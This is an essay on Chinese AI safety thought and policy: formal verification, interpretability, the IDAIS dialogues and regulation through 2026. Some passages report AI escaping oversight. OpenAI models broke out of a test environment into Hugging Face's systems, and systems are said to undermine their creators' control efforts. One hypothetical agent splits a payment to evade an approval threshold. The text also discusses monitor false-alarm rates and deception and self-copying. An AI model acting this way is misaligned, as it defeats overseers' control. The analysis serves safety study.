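One way to answer this objection is to make the world easier to verify instead of changing the proof. At the Inclusion Conference on the Bund in Shanghai in September 2026, Wang Mengdi, who heads Princeton University's AI innovation centre, said that AI will reach autonomous scientific discovery when the real world becomes more verifiable, and that giving models more knowledge is not the key (Li Danhong, 2026, *AI走向自主科学发现的关键，是让现实世界变得越来越可验证*). The idea applies to safety too. More upstream gauges would make the reservoir's world model more reliable, though it is harder to think of an equivalent for medical advice.

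Where people can state the requirement exactly, verification now works on a scale that would have seemed implausible a few years ago. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that if the zeta function ζ(s) equals zero for a complex number s, then s is either a negative even integer or has real part ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months, but "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it the next day. People only had to check that the statement and its definitions were right and that the checking software was sound.

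This fits He Jifeng's account of what is left for people to do, since their effort moves from writing the proof to writing the statement to be proved. The success does not carry over to alignment because nobody has a statement of alignment to check.

Computer code lies between these extremes, and Chinese researchers have started with it. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director Zhou Bowen argues that safety and capability should rise together along a 45-degree line, presented a project called SafeWork-V1. It is subtitled "Towards Formally Verifiable AI", but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) explains that the researchers verify code written by AI agents. Xinhua Silk Road's *“AI-45° Law” balances safety, performance* (2025) also reports that the laboratory first applied its techniques to software. Such a proof covers the program and not the model that wrote it, so the model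 could still write correct code for a harmful purpose. Even so, demand for these proofs is growing. DeepTech (2026), in *AI写代码谁来兜底？*, introduces a start-up led by Cao Qinxiang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University by asking who will vouch for code that AI writes.

Engineers can also use proofs to secure the environment a model runs in. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models. An engineer can specify the rule "No data may leave this environment except through these channels" and prove that an operating system or network filter enforces it, without proving anything about the model.

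The old obstacle to formal verification was the labour it required. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified the core of a small operating system in "seL4" (2009), 8,700 lines of code took about 200,000 lines of proof. Whitfield Diffie, who shared the 2015 Turing Award for his work on cryptography, expects AI to do this labour. At the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference in June 2026, he called formal methods the future of AI safety and said that present methods, which rely on feedback, work poorly, according to Zhidongxi's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026). The Riemann proof supports his view that AI can do the labour. But Diffie's method begins with a formal specification, so making proofs easier to produce doesn't answer the objection about human values. He Jifeng's demand that AI be verifiable is already reasonable for the software around a model and for some of the model's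 actions, but nobody can yet meet it for the behaviour of a chatbot as a whole.

### Explaining the network

The demand that AI never be a black box is harder still to meet. Anthropic has one of the best-known teams working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked for its method, its reply described carrying the one, the standard school method. A model's account of its reasons can therefore be wrong even when its answer is right. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

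Partial insight could still help people catch dangerous behaviour, but a monitor built on it would have to be very reliable. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of dangerous actions but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million actions, it would catch 95 of the 100 dangerous ones, miss five and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms. Staff would have to check about a hundred false alarms for each dangerous action they found.

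If a regulator took He Jifeng's phrase literally, no current large model would pass. The phrase works better as a direction for research. An alliance of mathematics institutes has taken up that research. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medalist, launched it at Tsinghua in October 2026, and one of its six tasks is to develop theory that supports AI's explainability and safety, according to the Beijing News's *丘成桐数学与人工智能实验室联盟成立* (2026).

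Verified results can be hard to understand. At a meeting in Beijing on 2 November 2026, the physicist Konstantin Novoselov worried that AI might generate knowledge that people cannot comprehend, and the roboticist Ryad Chellali said that the black box prevents people from reconstructing the knowledge between a question and its answer. *AI能解题不等于推动数学前进* (Zheng Xinwei, 2026) also quotes the Fields Medalist Efim Zelmanov, who complained that AI companies' solutions neither advanced mathematics nor educated a new generation. Zelmanov still regarded the solutions as unconfirmed claims. The Riemann proof removed that doubt less than three weeks later, but his complaint about education is close to He Jifeng's concern, because a student doesn't learn much number theory from knowing that a computer has verified 17 million lines.

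### Who chooses the question

He Jifeng thinks AI is good at carrying out tasks but has difficulty defining real research problems on its own. The Riemann proof does not contradict him, because Bernhard Riemann posed the question in the nineteenth century and generations of mathematicians had agreed that it mattered. The proof does not show whether an AI system would have picked an equally worthwhile question. But solving a problem and defining one are not entirely separate. A long proof raises many smaller questions, such as which intermediate result to try first, and consistently choosing those well takes much of what people call judgement.

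Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, took a position similar to He Jifeng's at the November meeting. Yaghi said that AI can generate more possibilities than anyone could explore, so the scarce skill is asking important questions and choosing among the possibilities based on evidence.

He Jifeng's other claim about AI's weaknesses, that it has trouble spotting hidden flaws and risks, was already doubtful for software when he made it. In April 2026 a group of scientists including Yao wrote that the most advanced systems could find and exploit vulnerabilities in the world's most closely examined code, including every major operating system and browser. He Jifeng's warning is stronger when the question is whether a program suits its users, because there is no clear test for that, while a vulnerability can be confirmed by checking whether the attack works.

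### The dialogues in Shanghai and London

The April statement came from IDAIS, through which Yao and Zhang Yaqin have made their most concrete proposals. The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Its participants warned that future systems might deceive people and escape their control, and that some existing ones "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts to control them. Earlier IDAIS statements had mostly placed such dangers in the future. According to Concordia AI, whose partial list of signatories includes Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the scientists called for:

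- safety assurances from the developers of the most advanced systems;
- global red lines for the behaviour of AI, with compliance that others can verify;
- investment in research on AI that is safe by design.

"Verifiable" is used here in a diplomatic sense, meaning that a government must be able to check whether a developer or another country is keeping its promise, perhaps from tests and records and possibly without a mathematical proof. Safety by design is closer to He Jifeng's wish to build safety in early. At a WAIC forum held by Concordia AI, Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, described existing alignment methods as fragile under deliberate attack and argued for secure systems designed with provable guarantees.

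The fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt with people who use AI to attack others. Yao and Zhang Yaqin both signed its statement, as Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records. The signatories expected that within a year criminals, terrorists or even individuals with minimal resources would gain some abilities for cyberattack that only states had possessed. They thought some damage was now likely and that biological misuse would follow more slowly. Tsinghua AIR published the full text, whose main demands were these:

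| | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | National testing capacity; agreed thresholds, set in a legal compact, that trigger tests before release | National testing capacity; tiered oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels |
| Access | Early access for vetted defenders; identity checks for users of the strongest models | Vetted users only, until better defences exist |
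| Openly released models | Delayed release where warranted, because nobody can recall a released model | Removal of dangerous biological knowledge from training data |
| Wider defences | Stronger critical infrastructure, shared threat information, modernised code and formal verification | Mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA; better detection and containment |

The English text gives the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation gives them as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This discrepancy is a reason to be careful about quoting these figures as Yao's or Zhang's estimate.

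The statement's signatories present formal verification as a way to strengthen digital infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks. This is much closer to He Jifeng's original work than verifying a language model would be, because engineers can write down the requirements for software that runs a water supply. He Jifeng agrees with the signatories that misuse becomes more dangerous as AI improves. But in his October remarks he put more weight on how developers build systems and how universities train people, while the London signatories concentrated on who gets access to a model and when.

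### Mei Hong's boundaries

Mei Hong is the closest comparison to He Jifeng, since both are software scientists and academicians of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In October 2026 an AI association of Peking University's Shanghai alumni compiled his recent remarks under the title *“我们不能主动让位”：梅宏院士给AI划的六条边界* (roughly, "'We cannot voluntarily give way': Academician Mei Hong's six boundaries for AI"). The compilation quotes Mei directly, and the association wrote the connecting commentary.

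Mei agrees with He Jifeng on explainability and considers the black box the greatest weakness of today's large language models. Mei also thinks these models may become the third milestone in the history of computing, after the computer and the internet. But he regards a model as a knowledge base compressed from existing text, which cannot make something out of nothing or exceed human expectations. He Jifeng made a similar point in October, when he said that the depth, limits and quality of everything AI produces depend on the depth of human understanding.

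The Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with the strong form of this view. The question had been open since 1859, so no existing text contained the answer. Mei allows that models can produce new combinations of what they have absorbed, and he could describe the proof as one. According to Wang Chun, the mathematician Noga Alon made a related point at the October forum, saying that AI was basically using existing methods. But if recombination can settle a question that mathematicians had long failed to answer, being restricted to it does not limit models much.

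Mei says that a new combination may be knowledge or a hallucination (false output that looks plausible), and that human experts have to determine which. He Jifeng also gives this job to people. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can now do most of it, provided that people have stated the problem correctly. Medicine and law have no equivalent, so the two men's advice still holds there.

They differ more over the future. Mei believes that today's large models cannot lead to AGI and will probably reach the limit of their abilities within a few years, though the quality of their output will keep improving. The Riemann proof gives no sign of such a limit, but one mathematical result cannot settle a forecast about the next few years. He Jifeng made no such forecast in his reported remarks, and his case for checking AI output would still hold if Mei were wrong.

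Mei also asks whether a job needs a large model at all, which He Jifeng's three demands don't address. At a data industry conference in Guiyang on 27 August 2026, Mei said that smaller discriminative models, which sort inputs into categories, outperform large models in many specific fields. Mei wanted a mixture of methods, including database queries, causal learning and symbolic systems that offset the uncertainty of neural networks. Using symbolic systems this way resembles Zhang Bo's third-generation AI. Smaller models would also help with verification, because proofs about networks become harder as the networks grow, and a system that only chooses between "cracked" and "sound" is easier to specify than one that can write anything.

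Mei's example was online government services, which have spared people in China many trips from office to office. He said that none of them are large models and that they work because somebody linked the data. An engineer can write a specification for such a service, much as for the bank's payment program, and prove that the code meets the specification.

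## Chinese policy and the scientists' part in it, 2017 to 2026

In July 2017, four months before the Xiangshan meeting, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan". The plan set 2025 as the target for a first body of AI laws and ethical norms, and for the ability to assess and control the 安全 (*anquan*, "safety" or "security") of AI. Officials have used that word ever since, for at least three different things:

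- **Control of content:** keeping a system from producing text or images that the state forbids.
- **Security of systems:** protecting models, data and networks against theft, attack and breakdown.
- **Human control:** making sure that people can direct, correct and stop an AI system.

A chatbot may leak its users' records even if it avoids every forbidden subject, and securing a server does not ensure that the programs on it will stop when ordered to.

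### From ethical norms to a pass mark

In September 2021, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued six ethical norms for AI, one of which included a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, sees this as the first hint that concerns about the most advanced AI had reached policy. But the norms were soft law from a single ministry and included no test of whether a developer had complied.

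The first binding rules were about content. Over the following year the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Providers had to complete safety evaluations, which Sheehan writes were meant to stop material that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights.

The "Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services" of July 2023 extended this approach to chatbots. Wang Junsheng (2026), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences writing in the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, calls them the first rules of their kind in the world. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", protect personal data and take steps against discrimination. If their service could sway public opinion, they must also complete a security assessment and register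 the algorithm. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it and correct the model, for instance by further training. The measures therefore require something close to aligning models with the state's content rules. They don't cover systems that aren't offered to the public in China, so a company could develop a dangerous model in the laboratory without breaching them.

In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set numerical thresholds for these duties in its "Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service". Reviewers must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be free of the risks on the standard's list. Most of those risks concern content, such as incitement against the state, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. The finished model must refuse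 at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

The 96 per cent rule allows 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. If exactly 160 turn up, the share of bad items in the whole collection is probably between 3.4 and 4.6 per cent. In a collection of a billion documents, 4 per cent is 40 million. This sampling checks the quality of what went into the model and doesn't measure how likely the model is to behave well. The standard also includes a request that providers be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it has no test for this.

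Alibaba's April 2025 report on its safety work, which Concordia AI summarises in *AI Safety in China #20*, gives an idea of what such rules lead to in practice. The company uses pre-approved answers for common questions. When it has no such answer, it screens both the question and the reply. Its data annotators follow detailed rulebooks, and the company logs their work so that others can trace it. Concordia AI found that the practices mostly served compliance with Chinese regulations and that the report did not discuss catastrophic risks.

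### Leaders take up loss of control

In October 2023 Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which repeats the call to keep AI always under human control. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Sheehan concludes that the plenum meant large-scale threats to the public, because the sentence follows passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section deals with AI-generated content. However, an official explainer then gave jobs and privacy as examples.

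On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies. Concordia AI considers this one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then. The session placed no duty on developers, and the official summary mentions neither generative AI nor AGI. An emergency system could deal with either a cyberattack or a model that had escaped control, so the second and third meanings both fit. A standards body later issued guidelines for AI emergency response, but Concordia AI reports in *AI Safety in China #23* that they refer only briefly to the risks of the most advanced models.

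Xi made the clearest official reference to human control on 17 July 2026, when he opened WAIC in person. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies describes the speech as his first known mention of loss of control (失控) as a risk specific to AI, in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University. In January he had used similar language about future technologies in general. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which Arcesati takes as a possible sign of concern about flaws in model design. He called for new laws, technical risk monitoring and emergency mechanisms. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected the most immediate result to be more capability testing before models are released and stricter rules on what companies may release.

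A commentator for the state broadcaster CCTV repeated the point in *共同促进全球人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), writing that technology must never escape human control and listing loss of control of autonomous systems alongside biased algorithms and deepfakes. These are the commentator's words, not Xi's. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and biological misuse of AI as risks. Later that month, it covered version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework.

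### A national law still in preparation

China has no general AI law that could include these ideas. DigiChina's *Forum* on an early proposal recounts that the State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one. Later legislative plans used different wording. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the expert drafts, denied that this meant the project had stalled. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, she argued that AI needed changes across the legal system, including to road traffic law, and not just one new statute. Legislators added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but it created no new legal requirements.

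Scholars filled the gap with their own drafts, none of which is legally binding. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed licences for high-risk applications, and its March 2025 version would protect whistleblowers who report serious dangers or falsified safety assessments. A group at Nanjing University published a short "basic law" in April 2026, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* counts as the third such expert proposal. Zhejiang University scholars followed in October. Another expert draft, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would require developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up human supervision and audit mechanisms.

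Officials made more frequent promises about an AI law in 2026. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up the law (TMTPost, *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, 2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official of the same agency, promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law, together with safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI. Qin Jianxing (2026), reporting this for the business magazine Caixin, noted that China still had no unified national AI law. Chinese bills usually need three readings in a standing committee that meets about every two months, so a law is unlikely until well into 2027. Until then, separate regulations and standards fill the role set out for a body of AI law in the 2017 plan.

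### Where He Jifeng's demands would help

Two of He Jifeng's three demands, that AI be verifiable and traceable, would do different amounts for the three kinds of 安全.

| Meaning of 安全 | What a proof could establish | What records could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Control of content | Every answer passes through a filter | Which service produced a text or picture |
| Security of systems | A program enforces an exact rule on access | Who entered a system and what they copied |
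| Human control | Listed actions need approval, and the stop command works | Who approved an action, and what they knew |

Proof is weakest for content, because it can show that every answer goes through the filter but not that the filter judges correctly. What officials forbid can also change suddenly. Traceability is easier to achieve, and the law already requires part of it. Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have required providers to label AI-generated content, with visible marks in many cases and hidden data in the file that identifies the provider. He Jifeng's demand goes further, because a label doesn't record, for example, who approved a hospital's use of a model.

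As an example of human control, suppose a company lets an AI agent pay invoices but requires a person to approve any payment above 10,000 yuan. An engineer can prove that the payment program enforces this rule, whatever the agent does. The agent could still split a 15,000-yuan bill into two payments of 7,500 unless the rule also covers totals. Approval can also become a formality. If 2,000 requests arrive in an eight-hour day, one reviewer has about 14 seconds for each. The proof still holds and the log shows who approved each payment, but the reviewer has little control over them.

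### How scientists reach officials

According to Sheehan, academics have more say in Chinese AI policy than company executives do because they tend to make up the government's advisory bodies. The best example is the committee behind the 2021 norms, chaired by Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar who later co-wrote the 2023 article on AI risks with Yao. The committee called for AI to always remain under human control, and two years later Xi's initiative used almost the same phrase. This is good evidence that experts' ideas reach leaders, though the phrase is simple enough that Xi's drafters could have arrived at it another way.

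Some scientists speak to the leadership directly. Gao Wen, who directs a large AI laboratory and is a dean at Peking University, led the Politburo's 2018 study session and sits on several high-level advisory bodies. In a 2021 paper, he and his co-authors argued that an AGI that repeatedly improved itself could far surpass human abilities, and that without sufficient countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". The paper came three years after his briefing, so it does not show what he told the Politburo.

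Zheng Nanning lectured at the Politburo session of April 2025. He is a computer vision specialist, an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, and he has rarely discussed large models in public. Three months after the session, according to Concordia AI, he warned at WAIC that AI which repeatedly improves itself could escape human control. He may have told the Politburo the same thing, but the official summary of the session gives only Xi's remarks.

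Scholars also write for the party press. Zhang Linghan wrote in *People's Daily* to defend the slower path to an AI law. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, wrote in one of that newspaper's journals that existential risk from AI should go on the national security agenda. He suggested an institution to coordinate safety work between government, industry and researchers, and mentioned the American AI Safety Institute as a possible model.

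The same month, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the AI Action Summit in France, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits some of the country's leading AI thinkers with building it. In 2024, Sheehan had reported rumours that prominent figures were lobbying for a Chinese counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, so experts appear to have created a body they had wanted. The association gives foreign institutes a Chinese partner to talk to, but that role does not in itself give it power over Chinese developers.

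The scientists' influence on policy may have been modest. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes an intense academic debate that seems to have had limited effect on policymaking. That can be true even though experts' phrases have appeared in speeches and voluntary frameworks, because binding rules have mostly followed the regulator's older interest in content. Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, describes Chinese policy as layers that run from binding regulations to voluntary standards, and the scientists' concerns are easier to find in the less binding layers.

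In official texts, the Chinese government calls for controllable AI and for algorithms that people can inspect, which is close to He Jifeng's three demands. This similarity isn't evidence that he influenced a rule, because CAICT's white paper had already made much of the vocabulary common by 2021. Officials could have taken it from there, from foreign guidelines or from any number of engineers.

### Development, extinction and values

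Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University, thinks that not developing AI is the greatest insecurity. In an interview with Xu Luyi (2026) of Caixin, he said that people can't demand absolute safety and stand still until they get it. He wants "agile governance", meaning rules that change as the technology does, with ethical principles built into engineering and monitoring throughout a model's life. His view is close to an old party saying, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The argument is a serious one, because delay harms patients waiting for a treatment, and a country with weak AI may be unable to defend itself against attackers with strong AI.

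Zeng Yi told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction, because people had not yet found a way to stop it exploiting their weaknesses and had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. He has since made a similar argument at the World Internet Conference, a forum organised by the regulator, the CAC. A report he led for the forum with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warns of risks to "even human survival" and of loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

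Gong's method is to watch a system in use and correct what goes wrong. That suits a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, since the company can fix it the next day. Zeng's worry is that the first serious error could leave nobody able to correct it. The two therefore disagree mainly about how likely such an error is and how soon it could happen. Gao Wen's statements show that severity and timing are separate questions. He wrote in 2021 that uncontrolled AGI would be catastrophic, but at WAIC in 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen argued there for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

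A *People's Daily* article of 26 November 2026, *用全人类共同价值塑造人工智能价值观* (roughly, "shaping AI's values with the common values of humanity"), argues that AI should carry six values that Xi often uses: peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. Much of the section on democracy is about giving developing countries an equal voice, but it also calls for algorithms transparent enough for the public to examine and hold to account. The article also says AI-generated content should carry traceable marks.

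At home, the 2023 measures name core socialist values as the standard. That list also contains democracy, freedom and justice, so the two lists share some wording, and the difficulty is deciding what the words mean and which value comes first. If someone asks a chatbot about a banned protest, freedom may favour a full answer and social harmony a refusal. Neither list ranks its values, but a developer who trains a model on comparisons between answers has to choose one over the other. Researchers at Beijing Foreign Studies University have tried to find such values inside language models. They built a bilingual test from the core socialist values, looked for the artificial neurons that became active with each value, and switched those neurons off to observe the effect. This method may show how a model represents a value, but it can't settle which value should take priority.

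### Does official concern extend to alignment?

Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders are worried about alignment in the sense AI safety researchers abroad use the word. She points out that "controllable" has also meant political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She mentions an essay in the party's theory journal just before Xi's speech, probably *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool", 2026), which appeared under the pen name Wen Ping. She reads the party as leaning towards a broad idea of control that includes preserving human judgement and power. A perfectly obedient chatbot could undermine that kind of control if people stopped thinking for themselves, a concern close to He Jifeng's worry about students.

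Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees a real change in China's posture but does not settle on a motive. When Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. Now that those models are near the frontier, the new language could reflect either the closer danger or foreign customers' demand for reassurance. As of July 2026, Lu wrote, China still imposed only modest requirements on the models themselves.

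The evidence on the other side comes mainly from technical documents. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the framework that TC260 published in September 2025. Standards committees write for engineers, so such passages are harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a speech to foreign guests. The TC260 standard of 2024 had already named deception and self-copying, two of the behaviours that alignment researchers worry about most. Together, these texts make it likely that at least some Chinese officials use "loss of control" in the technical sense. A compulsory test for deception before release, with a pass mark like the 96 per cent for training data, would be much stronger evidence than another speech.
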